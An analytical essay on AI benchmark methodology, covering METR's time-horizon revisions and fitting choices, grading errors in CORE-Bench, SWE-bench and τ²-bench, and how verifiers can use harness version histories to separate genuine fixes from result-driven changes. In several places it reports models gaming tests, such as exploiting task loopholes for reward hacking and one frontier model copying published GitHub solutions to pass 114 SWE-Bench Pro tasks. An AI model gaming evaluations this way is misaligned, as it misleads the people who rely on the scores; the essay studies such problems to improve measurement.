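METR changed its task list in January 2026, when it introduced Time Horizon 1.1 and moved to Inspect. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, which took the total from 170 to 228. Of the updated tasks, 27 had a new definition, 13 had a new estimate of the time a person needs, and 13 had both. The added tasks came from HCAST, METR's collection of software tasks, and had passed its quality checks only after the original study. Most of the removed or modified tasks had confusing descriptions, scoring errors or loopholes that made reward hacking easy.

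These are ordinary reasons for maintaining a test, but the new tasks moved the results in opposite directions for old and new models:

| Model | Original 50% time horizon | Time Horizon 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
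| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

METR says most of the changes came from the tasks and from random variation between runs. Its comparison of platforms supports this, since the new tasks raised o3's horizon from 94 to 116 minutes when the old platform was used for both measurements.

Because older models' horizons fell and newer models' rose, the recent trend became steeper. For models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, which raises the implied growth in horizons from about 4.6-fold a year to 6.9-fold. For models released since 2024, the doubling time fell from 109 days to 89. Over the whole period from 2019, the doubling time stayed at about 196 days, partly because METR had to reuse the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. A writer could accurately report either that the revision left the long-run trend unchanged or that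 it made recent progress look much faster.

The new doubling time of 131 days is just inside the old estimate's 95% interval of 129 to 211 days. That interval describes how much the estimate would vary with an entirely new set of tasks. Because 155 of the original 170 tasks are still in the suite, falling inside the interval is weaker evidence that the two estimates agree than it would be if all the tasks were new. METR also re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, so a small part of the change may come from the different set of models.

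METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, which it calls a natural result of updating the pool "without having a rigid selection criteria". It considers the new suite better overall, with good reason. The number of tasks that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31, and the upper end of Claude Opus 4.5's interval fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. However, METR has measured human times for only five of those 31 tasks and relies on estimates for the rest. Nothing suggests that METR chose tasks to produce a steeper trend, but without a written rule for selecting tasks, an outsider can't rule out that knowledge of earlier results influenced the selection.

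### Turning results into a time horizon

METR also has to choose a statistical model to turn passes and failures into a time horizon. METR gives the chance that an agent completes a task as

p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

This is the logistic curve introduced earlier, with t the human time, h the 50% time horizon and β the slope. For each agent, METR finds the values of h and β that maximize the weighted log-likelihood, a measure of how well the curve predicts the results:

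Σ w × (S log p + (1 − S) log(1 − p))

S is the agent's success rate on a task. Each task's weight w is one divided by the square root of the number of tasks in the same family, so a family of 16 similar tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks. Dropping these weights changes the horizons by less than 10%.

The fitted curve also gives the horizon at any other success rate p, which is h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β). With h at 12 hours, the 80% horizon is about 71 minutes if the slope β is 0.6 and three hours if the slope is a steeper 1. With a slope of 0.6, the curve gives the agent a 37% chance on a 30-hour task. METR's longest tasks are about that long, so the data provide little evidence of how the curve behaves beyond that point.

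On March 3, 2026, METR corrected a mistake that affected the slope of its fitted curves. The fitting procedure multiplied the log-likelihood by a constant C and subtracted a regularization penalty, the sum of β². METR had set C to 10, which made the penalty strong enough to flatten every curve. A strong agent succeeds on most of the tasks, so a flatter curve that still fits those successes reaches 50% at a longer task length. A weak agent fails most of the tasks, so a flatter curve reaches 50% at a shorter length. The mistake therefore tended to exaggerate the difference between old and new models. METR raised C to 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible, and recent models' 50% horizons fell by up to 20%.

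The researcher who explained the correction then tried other reasonable ways to fit the curve. The choice affected Claude Opus 4.6 most, because it could do most of the tasks and had the longest horizon at the time, 11 hours 59 minutes. Like other models, it occasionally failed very easy tasks. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on those tasks, so even a few failures make the slope shallower. When the researcher changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell to 9 hours, even though its results had improved. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. A tester who tried to raise a strong model's headline figure by excluding a few easy tasks as broken could therefore lower it.

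The alternatives included a single slope for all models, a ceiling of 99.5% on the chance of success, curves with thicker tails, and smoothing methods that assume no particular shape. They reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. For Opus 4.6, the highest and lowest estimates differed by a factor of about 1.5 at the 50% level and 2 at the 80% level. The researcher found that the single shared slope best predicted results on task families left out of the fitting. This slope implies a horizon of a little over eight hours for Opus 4.6.

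Excluding the public tasks has a larger effect. About 15% of METR's tasks have published descriptions and solutions, so a model might have seen them in training. Leaving them out changes most models' 50% horizons by only 5 to 10%, but reduces Opus 4.6's to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of that reduction comes from the suite's five machine-learning research tasks, which METR took from a benchmark called RE-Bench. On four of them, Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0 to 50% of its attempts and Opus 4.6 in 86 to 100%.

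A leak could explain such a jump, but METR thinks the scores are probably legitimate. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, simple checks found no sign of memorization, and Opus 4.6 also does well on similar optimization tasks elsewhere. METR could reasonably have used only private tasks from the start. Adopting that rule after seeing Opus 4.6's score would have cut the model's horizon by 40%, even though the choice between public and private tasks had hardly mattered for earlier models.

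The human times are another source of error. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts by people fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of four. The tasks that appear longest are likely to include some with overestimated times, which inflates the horizons of strong models. The researcher estimated the size of this bias by adding extra noise to the task lengths, observing how the horizon changed and extrapolating back to no noise at all. The adjustment is very uncertain, but it lowers the estimates for Opus 4.6 considerably:

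| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Adjusted for noise in task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise, with 99.5% ceiling | 5 hours 9 minutes |

In response to concerns about these choices, the researcher argues that reasonable alternatives generally stay within METR's confidence intervals and that task selection is the largest source of uncertainty. The intervals already account for task selection, because METR calculates them by repeatedly resampling task families, tasks and attempts. The results for Opus 4.6 mostly support this argument. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the model's 95% interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. Only the lowest figure in the table falls outside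 that range, by a small margin. Cotra, who works at METR, attributes the interval's width to the small number of very long tasks and to the model having nearly saturated the suite.

The interval is so wide, though, that staying inside it is a weak test. Most of the alternatives also lower the 50% horizon, which suggests a bias rather than scatter around the published figure. A developer that wanted to present Opus 4.6 as less autonomous could have picked seven hours and defended it as well as METR can defend 12 hours.

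Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 26 models on the 228 tasks, replacing the straight-line relationship between the logarithm of human time and difficulty with a flexible curve. They found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI models. A rise in the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore represents much less progress than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. The new curve most changed the estimates for older models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, moving some outside METR's published 95% intervals.

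Nguyen and Fithian chose between statistical models by how well they predicted results on task families not used in fitting. Both of their models beat the shared-slope version on all 12 of their measures, and the shared-slope version beat METR's standard one on 11. This criterion doesn't favour a long or a short horizon, which makes it harder for an analyst to steer the result. Their data also show that repeated runs add less information than their number suggests. A model's attempts at a task all had the same outcome 83% of the time, compared with the roughly 60% expected if runs were independent.

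The growth rate is less sensitive than the horizons to how analysts treat human times. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) included people's failed attempts, which METR's averages leave out. Those people might have needed longer than the ones who succeeded, so including them raises the estimated task lengths, and the models' horizons rise by 28 to 47%. A systematic error in human times as large as the typical difference between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because lengthening all the tasks by a similar proportion also raises every model's horizon by a similar proportion. The analysis couldn't test whether METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make the longest tasks look shorter than they should and might change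 the trend.

### METR's November 2026 update

Kinniment and colleagues published METR's latest capability results, with a set of robustness checks, on November 20, 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months (about 110 days). Under Time Horizon 1.1, the doubling time was 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024.

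Any difference between these rates could be partly due to the tasks, because the new suite includes much longer ones. A working week is also longer than any task in the previous suite, so METR could not have measured a horizon that long on it without extrapolating. Comparing GPT-6 Astra with the 12 hours of Claude Opus 4.6 requires results for both models on the same tasks, because the previous revision of the suite raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% without any change to the model.

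The update also includes more open-ended work, on which models did worse. METR's staff found the models' evaluation designs useless, and Newsroom America reports that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If a tester averaged such tasks with coding tasks, the score would depend largely on the proportion of each. For example, a model that passes 90% of the coding tasks and 10% of the open-ended tasks would score 82% if a tenth of the tasks were open-ended, and 50% if half were.

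## Telling a bug fix from a change driven by the result

Many of the changes described so far repaired something that was broken. But even when every correction to a verdict is right, the corrections can bias the score if the tester checks only the failures or only the passes. Removing broken tasks can bias a score in the same way.

Suppose a grader passes an agent on 60 of 100 tasks. Five of those passes and five of the 40 failures are wrong, so the agent's true score is also 60. A tester who checks only the failures will correct five of them and report 65. Checking only the passes would give 55, and checking both would give 60.

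If there are F false failures and P false passes, the original score is off by P − F. Correcting only the false failures leaves it too high by P, which is a smaller error only if F is more than twice P. The tester can't know that without reading some passes, but a random sample is enough to estimate P. If the tester reads 20 of the 60 passes and finds two mistakes, there are probably about six in all.

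### Five tests for a legitimate fix

A fix is easiest to trust when someone can show the defect without citing the score. A low score may mean a broken test or a weak model, so treating it as proof of a bug would make every disappointing result a reason for repairs. METR's correction to its curve fitting meets this standard because the faulty penalty was visible in the settings.

Another case comes from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public ranking run by researchers at Princeton. On its airline customer-service benchmark, HAL's general-purpose agent trailed a purpose-built scaffold by 13 points on the tasks that involve the database. Liu (2026) found in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* that the grader runs only when a conversation formally ends, and the general-purpose agent often stopped without formally ending it. HAL had graded 98% of the purpose-built scaffold's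 attempts but only 51% of the general-purpose agent's, and had recorded the rest as failures. This difference in how many attempts were graded shows the fault regardless of the scores.

Teams should also check passes for defects as thoroughly as they check failures, for the reason given in the example of 100 tasks. A team that spends an hour on each failure and a minute on each pass will still find mostly false failures.

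The fix should apply to every model in the comparison, because a fault rarely affects them all equally. When Liu graded all the airline conversations under the benchmark's own rule, the general-purpose agent's accuracy rose from 30% to 43%, the purpose-built scaffold's accuracy barely changed, and the gap between them disappeared. Even a sound, publicly announced fix can change a ranking. The maintainers of τ²-bench, another customer-service benchmark, corrected its grader for banking tasks. No pass became a failure in the attempts that Liu regraded, but Gemini 3 Flash rose from ninth place to a tie for fifth. A developer that applied this fix only to its own model could have gained places that it would have lost once its rivals were regraded too.

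Testers should rescore or rerun every result that the defect affected, then check the rescoring. Liu found that τ²-bench's regrading command misread four files of telecom results and rebuilt the test environment without some of its tools. The scores fell by 59 to 82 points, with no error message about the grading. Testers can catch this kind of problem with little effort by regrading some attempts whose results shouldn't change.

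Finally, testers should publish the old and new scores together. Readers can then see how much the fix changed the score and still compare the old score with results from before the fix. HAL's maintainers confirmed Liu's findings within five weeks and added warnings to the leaderboard, but by early November 2026 they had not changed the scores. Readers of the leaderboard learn that the general-purpose agent's score is too low, but they have to look elsewhere for a more accurate one.

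A team may still have started its search for errors because it disliked a score. That matters less if the search covers both sides, since the corrections can then go either way, but it still matters for errors the search misses.

### CORE-Bench, step by step

Anthropic's account of Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench gave only the first and last scores, 42% and 95%. The HAL team, which maintains the benchmark, published the intermediate score in December 2025 in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. The model scored 42% with HAL's standard scaffold, CORE-Agent. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, ran it with Claude Code and got 78%. The HAL team then regraded eight tasks by hand and removed one, which raised the score to 95%. The new scaffold added 36 points, and the changes to grading added 17.

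The team could show most of the grading defects without citing the score. It had run each task three times by hand and accepted answers within a 95% prediction interval, a range that should contain the result of a further run 95% of the time. With three runs, the range extends about five standard deviations either side of their average. If the three results are identical, it shrinks to a single number, and the grader rejects an answer that differs only in a late decimal place. Anyone could find this fault by reading the grading rule. The removed task needed a dataset from a web address that no longer worked, which is just as easy to confirm. Some other tasks had ambiguous instructions, so the team had to judge whether the agent's interpretation was reasonable.

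According to the account, the team verified Opus 4.5's answers on the affected tasks and graded each one as correct. The account recommends manual checks for the "last mile" of unsolved tasks, but it doesn't say whether anybody checked the tasks already marked as passed. All the errors it describes had lowered scores.

The fix fails the test of equal treatment because HAL's leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, gives a corrected score only for Opus 4.5 with Claude Code. It lists that entry's original score of 77.78% alongside the corrected 95.5%. The runner-up, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the same scaffold, has 62.22%. The gap between the two models is about 16 points under the old grading, but about 33 if the corrected Opus 4.5 score is compared with the uncorrected Sonnet 4.5 score. The same grader may also have rejected correct answers from Sonnet 4.5, and from Opus 4.5 under CORE-Agent.

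The team did publish the old score beside the new one, so readers can check the arithmetic. The old score of 78% means 35 passes out of 45, or 10 failures. If the eight regraded tasks and the removed one had all been failures, only one failure would remain, but the account reports two. The new score of 95.5% also matches two failures, with 42 passes out of 44. So one of the nine tasks had probably counted as a pass already, and the account doesn't identify which.

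Some of the same researchers later checked passes as well as failures. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used language models to search the records of agents' runs. For tasks graded as failures, they looked for correct work that the grader had rejected. For passes, they looked for faulty reproductions and wrong calculations. On all tasks, they checked whether an agent could copy the answer from a file already there. They then read every failure and every flagged task themselves. They found 15 errors in the tasks or their grading, and 20 tasks that allowed shortcuts. Shortcuts can produce false passes, which a search limited to failures would miss.

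Nadgir and colleagues built a corrected version with 39 tasks, ten of them new. Opus 4.5 scored 90% on it with Claude Code and 82% with CORE-Agent, a gap of about 8 points, compared with 36 on the old version. The task lists and reasoning settings differ, so the original gap wasn't necessarily wrong, but it is a poor guide to how much better Claude Code is in general. The 95% also looks somewhat high as an estimate of the model's ability, although the interval around the 90% is wide, from 76% to 96%, because there are only 39 tasks.

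### Errors that only capable agents reveal

The HAL team argues that it could not have found many of these errors earlier. When it built CORE-Bench, the best agents scored around 20%. Opus 4.5 often solved a task by a correct method that the team hadn't expected, and the automatic grader marked the solution wrong.

A maintainer with limited time has a good reason to review strong agents' failures first. If a grader rejects one correct answer in five, an agent that solves 20% of the tasks loses 4 points, while an agent that solves 95% loses 19. Most of the weak agent's failures are also genuine, so a reviewer would have to read many of them to find one grading error. Strong agents fail rarely, and a large share of their failures may be grading errors.

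But capable agents also find more ways to pass without doing the work. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes several rounds of repairs to SWE-Bench Pro, and reports that a frontier model copied published solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks that it passed. With GitHub blocked, it passed only 237 of those tasks. A reviewer who read only failures would have missed the other 114, which are 16% of the benchmark's 731 tasks.

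### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a larger check, covering 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. OpenAI chose these tasks because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers examined each task, and another team rechecked any problem they reported.

Reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required details of one specific solution. One task, for example, is to make a program read Python's type hints, but its tests import a function called `get_annotation` that the task never mentions, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the description, and 5.1% had other problems.

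The 82 flawed tasks make up 16% of the benchmark's 500. OpenAI didn't include the other 362 in this review, so the true share could be higher. It is probably well below the 59% found in the sample, because tests that reject correct work make a task look hard, and tasks that looked hard were more likely to be sampled.

OpenAI describes no matching review of the tasks that o3 solved. It did examine some suspicious passes by a later model, GPT-5.2, which had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one, the tests required a parameter that the task didn't name, and the model recalled it in its reasoning from the software's release notes. OpenAI took this as evidence that solutions had leaked into training data. OpenAI used the audit to justify dropping the benchmark rather than to correct a score, so the one-sided sample didn't inflate any published result.

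Two research groups have since estimated how much corrections on each side could change scores on this benchmark. Both used the top 30 agents on its leaderboard, but at different dates.

*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) looked for tests that were too strict. Two language models compared each task's description with its tests and flagged 23% of the tasks. A language model then loosened the flagged tests, and the researchers regraded 2,186 failed solutions. Of these, 61% now passed, enough to raise the agents' scores by 7 to 12 points.

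Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, looked for tests that were too weak. They wrote plausible but wrong solutions, added tests that would reject them, and regraded 11,041 solutions that had previously passed. The new tests rejected 20% of those. The agents' scores fell by 14.6 points on average, and the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

An agent with a published score of 75% might therefore score about 84% after a typical correction of the first kind and about 60% after one of the second. Each study looked for errors in only one direction, so neither gives a true score. Adding the two effects isn't safe either, because each repair introduces its own errors.

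Aggarwal and Hu measured this problem by telling the language model to loosen tests that both judges had considered sound, and 29% of the solutions that had failed then passed. They read some of those solutions on the five tasks that produced most of the changes and found that many fixed the reported case but missed a related one. Their checks required a loosened test to reject the original faulty code and accept the reference solution, but a test can do both and still accept other wrong solutions. They therefore treat the increase of up to 12 points as an upper bound. By contrast, Yu and colleagues' new tests were too strict on 53 of the 500 tasks, and they had to correct those by hand.

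OpenAI's next audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026), looked for both kinds of error. It estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 tasks are broken. The engineers and the AI-assisted review disagreed most about tests so incomplete that a partial fix can pass. Engineers judged this the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, but the AI-assisted review did so in only 4.1%. An audit that relied on the AI-assisted review alone would have missed many of the errors that raise scores. OpenAI withdrew its earlier advice to use SWE-Bench Pro.

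### Searches that don't begin with one model's failures

A tester can avoid starting from failures by letting a fixed rule choose which questions to inspect. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, developed such a rule at Stanford, using statistics from educational testing. They start with a table that shows whether each of many models answered each question correctly. If the average score is a fair summary of a model's ability, then the chance that model i answers question j correctly is

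p = σ(θᵢ − zⱼ)

where θᵢ is the model's ability, zⱼ is the question's difficulty and σ is the logistic function that METR also uses. Under this formula, a better model has a better chance on every question. Models that get one question right should therefore tend to get the others right too, so the correlation between any two questions can't be negative. A question with a low or negative average correlation with the rest is suspicious, because strong models are failing it while weaker ones pass.

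The method finds different kinds of fault. In one primary-school maths question that asked for a total in dollars, the grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00", which penalized models that wrote amounts the way the question did. A safety question used "bird" as slang for a woman, and models that missed the slang and wrote about actual birds scored better. These were false passes, because the models seemed to avoid a harmful stereotype only by misunderstanding the question.

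Human experts reviewed the 50 questions that the method ranked as most suspicious in each of nine benchmarks. On the benchmark where the method worked best, 84% of the 50 were flawed. On GSM8K, a maths benchmark, the experts found 16 faulty questions that an earlier revision had missed. That revision had already moved DeepSeek-R1 from third-lowest to second place in the ranking.

The correlations fix the order in which experts review the questions, and no single developer's result determines which ones they read. The method needs a large and varied group of models. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 from at least ten organizations, which is hard to arrange for an expensive agent benchmark. A sound question can also look suspicious if it tests a different skill from the rest. If every model fails a question because its answer key is wrong, there is no variation to correlate, so the method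 can't detect the fault. It could miss the strictest tests in SWE-bench Verified for this reason.

Reviewers can also start from the benchmark's files. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use language models to cross-check each task's instructions, reference solution and grading code, with agents' runs as optional evidence. A full audit of 50 bioinformatics tasks cost under $15, so a maintainer could afford to audit every task before any model attempts it.

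### Repairing a benchmark continually

Benchmark builders have been slow to adopt regular checks. According to Stanford HAI's *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025), most of those the researchers approached agreed that measurements should be more reliable but were often reluctant to commit to continuous improvement.

Terminal-Bench's *Continuous Benchmarks* argues that builders should keep correcting a benchmark after release, just as developers keep fixing software, which is partly why users trust it. A typical task in the latest Terminal-Bench has about 20 files and 4,000 lines of code, so nobody can see at a glance whether it works. However carefully builders test a task beforehand, new agents will keep finding unexpected solutions and loopholes. *Continuous Benchmarks* therefore recommends releasing a benchmark early, encouraging bug reports and publishing frequent corrections. Builders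 often leave known faults in place because they don't want to advertise flaws or pay for a new leaderboard, but *Continuous Benchmarks* argues that a broken benchmark isn't neutral, because people make decisions based on its scores.

It proposes doing only as much rework as each change requires. Results carry over if a change doesn't meaningfully affect scores, the maintainers regrade stored outputs if only the grader changed, and they rerun agents if the task itself changed. Version labels record which of these applies. For every revised task, the reference solution must succeed and an agent that does nothing must fail. Capable agents also attempt the task normally, and another agent tries to cheat.

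This seems better than leaving faults in place, and the checks with idle and cheating agents would catch some false passes. But the bug reports may be one-sided, because developers have a reason to report a faulty test when it lowers their agent's score and to keep quiet when it raises the score. The maintainers would have to search the passing results for errors themselves.

Frequent updates also make it more likely that people will compare scores from different versions. Liu found that one τ²-bench release changed the grading criteria for 14 of 50 airline tasks without warning that old and new scores weren't comparable. Regrading four older sets of results under the new criteria changed 77 of 800 verdicts, in both directions, and reversed the ranking of two models. Continually repairing a benchmark therefore works only if maintainers update the whole leaderboard each time.

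### Borderline cases

A clarified prompt may correct an unfair task or give away the answer. In one SWE-Bench Pro task, an agent had to list the applications installed on a Mac. The tests required the name "Sample" rather than "Sample.app", but the instructions didn't say to remove the ending, and every agent failed. Dan and colleagues added that requirement, and all five systems they compared then passed. Their rule was that instructions must state any behaviour the tests check, but not how the reference solution achieves it. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, then had to solve the task from the new text alone.

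That trial shows the new instructions are sufficient, but instructions that gave away the solution would pass it even more easily. So a reviewer also has to compare the new text with the reference solution and delete anything a fair description wouldn't need. If both checks succeed, the clarification is a fix. The tester must then rerun every model, because the agents have new information.

A higher time limit is a fix if the old limit was there only to save money or if slow machines used up the time. If speed was part of what the test measured, the higher limit makes it a different test. The benchmark's original description may show which applies. Before rerunning anything, the tester can work out how much a higher limit could change the score. Dan and colleagues allowed 50 minutes per task, and Gemini 3.8 Flash reached the limit on 78 of 642 tasks. It passed 65 of those with the code it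 had written by then, so more time could have added at most 13 passes, or 2 percentage points.

A second attempt is harder to justify for runs that ended badly. In a separate comparison of scaffolds, Dan and colleagues repeated runs that had timed out or crashed without a passing grade. They applied this rule to all nine combinations of model and scaffold, so nobody could choose which ones it helped. The rule still gives extra chances to the combinations that time out most, and it can only raise scores because a rerun never replaces a pass. Publishing the results of the first attempts as well would show how much scores rose. Repeating a run is an ordinary repair if the logs confirm that a machine fault caused the crash.

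A loosened test is legitimate if the task description allows the solution that the old test rejected. Reviewers should decide this without knowing which model wrote the solution, and should confirm that the new test still rejects solutions known to be wrong. Dan and colleagues avoided the problem by discarding tasks whose tests would have had to change to fit the instructions. This protects the meaning of the remaining tests but leaves fewer tasks. They discarded 89 of the 731, for this and other reasons.

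Replacing a scaffold is usually not a bug fix. Switching from CORE-Agent to Claude Code raised Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench by 36 points but lowered Opus 4.1's from 51% to 42%. CORE-Agent evidently worked for some models, so the Claude Code result belongs in a separate row of the leaderboard. The switch would count as a bug fix if somebody could identify a specific fault in CORE-Agent, such as a tool that returned the wrong file, and reproduce it without running a model.

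## What a harness's version history can show a verifier

An outsider can't tell a legitimate fix from a result-driven change by looking at the published score. A verifier, an outside party who checks a developer's claims, can learn much more from the harness's version history, the dated record of changes to its code, prompts, graders and task lists. The verifier also needs the logs of individual runs to check whether any results existed before a change, since only then is the change post hoc.

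### The records

Developers usually keep harness code in Git, a system that stores each saved change as a commit, with an author, a date, a message and the exact lines that changed. A verifier would ask for five kinds of record:

| Record | What it can establish |
|---|---|
| Code commits | What changed in the scaffold, grader or score calculation, and in what order |
| Prompt and rubric files | The exact instructions available to the model or judge at each version |
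| Task lists | Which tasks counted on a given date, and which ones the tester added or dropped |
| Changelogs | The maintainers' stated reason for a change, and whether they expected it to affect scores |
| Run logs | Which model ran, when, under which code and settings, and with what result |

A commit shows that a version of the harness existed, but a verifier needs a run log to confirm that somebody used it. By default, Inspect writes a log for every evaluation, even if it fails or the tester interrupts it. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log* lists what a log can contain, including the start time, model settings, tasks, installed package versions and Git commit. A "dirty" flag means the folder also contained uncommitted changes or files. If the run behind a published score has this flag, the commit may not fully describe the code that ran, and the verifier has to ask for the rest.

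Some changes don't appear in the harness's code. A tester can alter certain Inspect settings, such as the message limit, during a run, and the log records the new value, the time and who made the change. Logs also show which limit stopped an attempt and which errors led to a retry. If the tester corrects a score with Inspect's editing function, the log keeps the original beside the new one, with the editor's name and reason, according to UK AISI's *Log Files*. UK AISI's *inspect log* describes a command for excluding attempts from a finished run. This command also keeps the earlier scores, so a verifier can undo the exclusions and recalculate the result.

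### Version numbers in Inspect Evals

Inspect Evals is a public collection of more than 200 evaluations that run on Inspect. Its *Task Versioning* rules give each evaluation a version such as 3-A. The number goes up when a change could make a model's results no longer comparable with its earlier ones. Such changes include new prompts, data or scoring logic, and bug fixes that affect results. The letter goes up when an interface change could break users' commands, such as renaming the setting `max_toks` to `max_tokens`.

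A new evaluation starts at version 1-A, and one change can raise both the number and the letter. Neither ever goes back, so 1-C can become 2-D but not 2-A. Every increase needs an entry in the evaluation's own changelog. The collection as a whole has a separate version number. Under Inspect Evals' *Versioning and Changelog Policy*, the collection's changelog also lists the new version of any evaluation whose number or letter has gone up.

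MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, moved from version 3-A to 4-B in February 2026, when its maintainers raised a time limit to six minutes and made processor and memory settings adjustable. Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* illustrates this change with made-up scores. GPT-4o scores 90.9% on version 3 and GPT-5 95.5% on version 4, but the longer time limit could explain some or all of the difference. To compare both models on one version, the tester can rerun GPT-4o on version 4, where it scores 92.0%, or run GPT-5 on version 3, where it scores 94.0%. The standard errors are 4 to 7 points, so even these comparisons don't show that GPT-5 is better.

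Inspect Evals' *Running a Specific Version of an Evaluation Task* explains that a user can recover version 3-A by finding the commit that introduced 4-B and installing the commit before it. This labeling scheme dates only from February 18, 2026, so for earlier results a verifier has to search the code for older labels such as "2.0.1".

A higher version number shows that the maintainers thought a change could affect results. It doesn't show the size or direction of the effect, or whether they had seen any results when they made the change. Inspect Evals treats two logs with the same number as comparable, but the number covers only the evaluation. The two runs may have used different releases of Inspect itself, which can also affect results. According to UK AISI's *Changelog*, a release on October 9, 2026 corrected the order of text and images in some prompts, with a warning that baselines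 "may shift on rerun". The release three days earlier fixed two scoring functions that could give full marks when the target answer was effectively blank. A verifier should therefore also compare the package versions in the logs.

### Checking a history step by step

Suppose a developer compares its own model, A, with a rival, B, on 200 data-analysis tasks. It publishes a score of 61% for A and 59.5% for B. The records contain eight entries:

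| Date | Entry | Content |
|---|---|---|
| March 2 | Commit 1 | First complete harness, with a limit of 50 messages per attempt |
| March 3 | Run 1 | A passes 104 tasks (52%) |
| March 4 | Run 2 | B passes 112 tasks (56%) |
| March 5 | Commit 2 | The grader now accepts "3.50" where the answer key has "3.5" |
| March 5 | Rescoring | A has 110 passes (55%) and B has 119 (59.5%) |
| March 9 | Commit 3 | The limit rises to 80 messages, "to stop cutting agents off early" |
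| March 10 | Run 3 | A passes 122 tasks (61%) |
| March 12 | Commit 4 | The developer adds the table of published results |

The verifier first puts the commits and runs on one timeline. She matches each run to its commit by the commit identifier in the run log, because a commit's date comes from its author's computer and can be wrong.

Next she works out which results the developer could have seen before each change. She treats a run's results as visible from the start of the run, since Inspect can display scores while a run is in progress. Commits 2 and 3 both came after the developer could see that A was behind, so timing alone doesn't make one more suspicious than the other.

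She then checks which models the developer tested again. The developer rescored both models after changing the grader but reran only model A after raising the message limit.

To check the grader, she applies the old version to the stored outputs of runs 1 and 2, and it reproduces the original scores of 104 and 112 passes. The new grader turned six of A's failures and seven of B's into passes. She reads all 13, along with a random sample of the other verdicts, finds no mistakes, and concludes that the fix is sound. Under the old grader, run 3 has 115 passes, or 57.5%, and A still leads B by 1.5 points, so the fix isn't the source of A's lead.

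Assessing the effect of the message limit normally requires reruns, but a verifier can do an easier check first using the logs. In run 1, 15 of A's attempts stopped at the limit, and in run 2, 18 of B's did. The developer had a real problem to fix, but it affected B at least as often as A.

If the agent doesn't know its message limit, the first 50 messages of an 80-message attempt show what would have happened under the old 50-message limit. In run 3, A had finished 113 of its 122 passes by message 50, so the higher limit accounts for nine of the 12 passes that A gained. Ordinary variation between runs accounts for the other three.

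The verifier runs B with the higher limit on 100 tasks chosen at random, and five of its passes come after message 50. This suggests that B would gain about 5 points, with a standard error of about 2, and score roughly 64.5%. A, which led by 1.5 points, would then trail by about 3.5. Neither gap is larger than the noise on 200 tasks, so she can't conclude that B is better, only that the published comparison gave A more messages than B. The developer should run B on all 200 tasks with the higher limit, or report the 56.5% that A had reached by message 50.

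If commit 3 had rewritten the prompt, this shortcut wouldn't work, and she would have to run each model under both prompts. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, reruns alone changed about 5% of outcomes on the spreadsheet tasks. At that rate, the difference between two runs of 100 tasks has a standard deviation of about 2.2 points, so she could detect only effects of at least 4 or 5 points.

### Epoch AI's changelog

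Epoch AI publishes a changelog for its version of SWE-bench Verified. On February 12, 2026, it released version 2.0.0, which made major changes to the scaffold, the software environments and the token limits. Epoch reran "key models", and their scores rose significantly. Its default chart now shows only results from version 2.0.0 onwards, so readers are unlikely to mistake the upgrade for progress in the models.

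The entry leaves out details a verifier would want: the size of the increase, how much of it came from each of the three changes, and the rule for choosing the key models. She could work out some of this by comparing the scores of models that ran under both versions. But the three changes were introduced together, so separating their effects would take new runs.

Epoch marked three later updates as not expected to affect existing scores:

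- Version 2.0.1, on February 13, upgraded Inspect.
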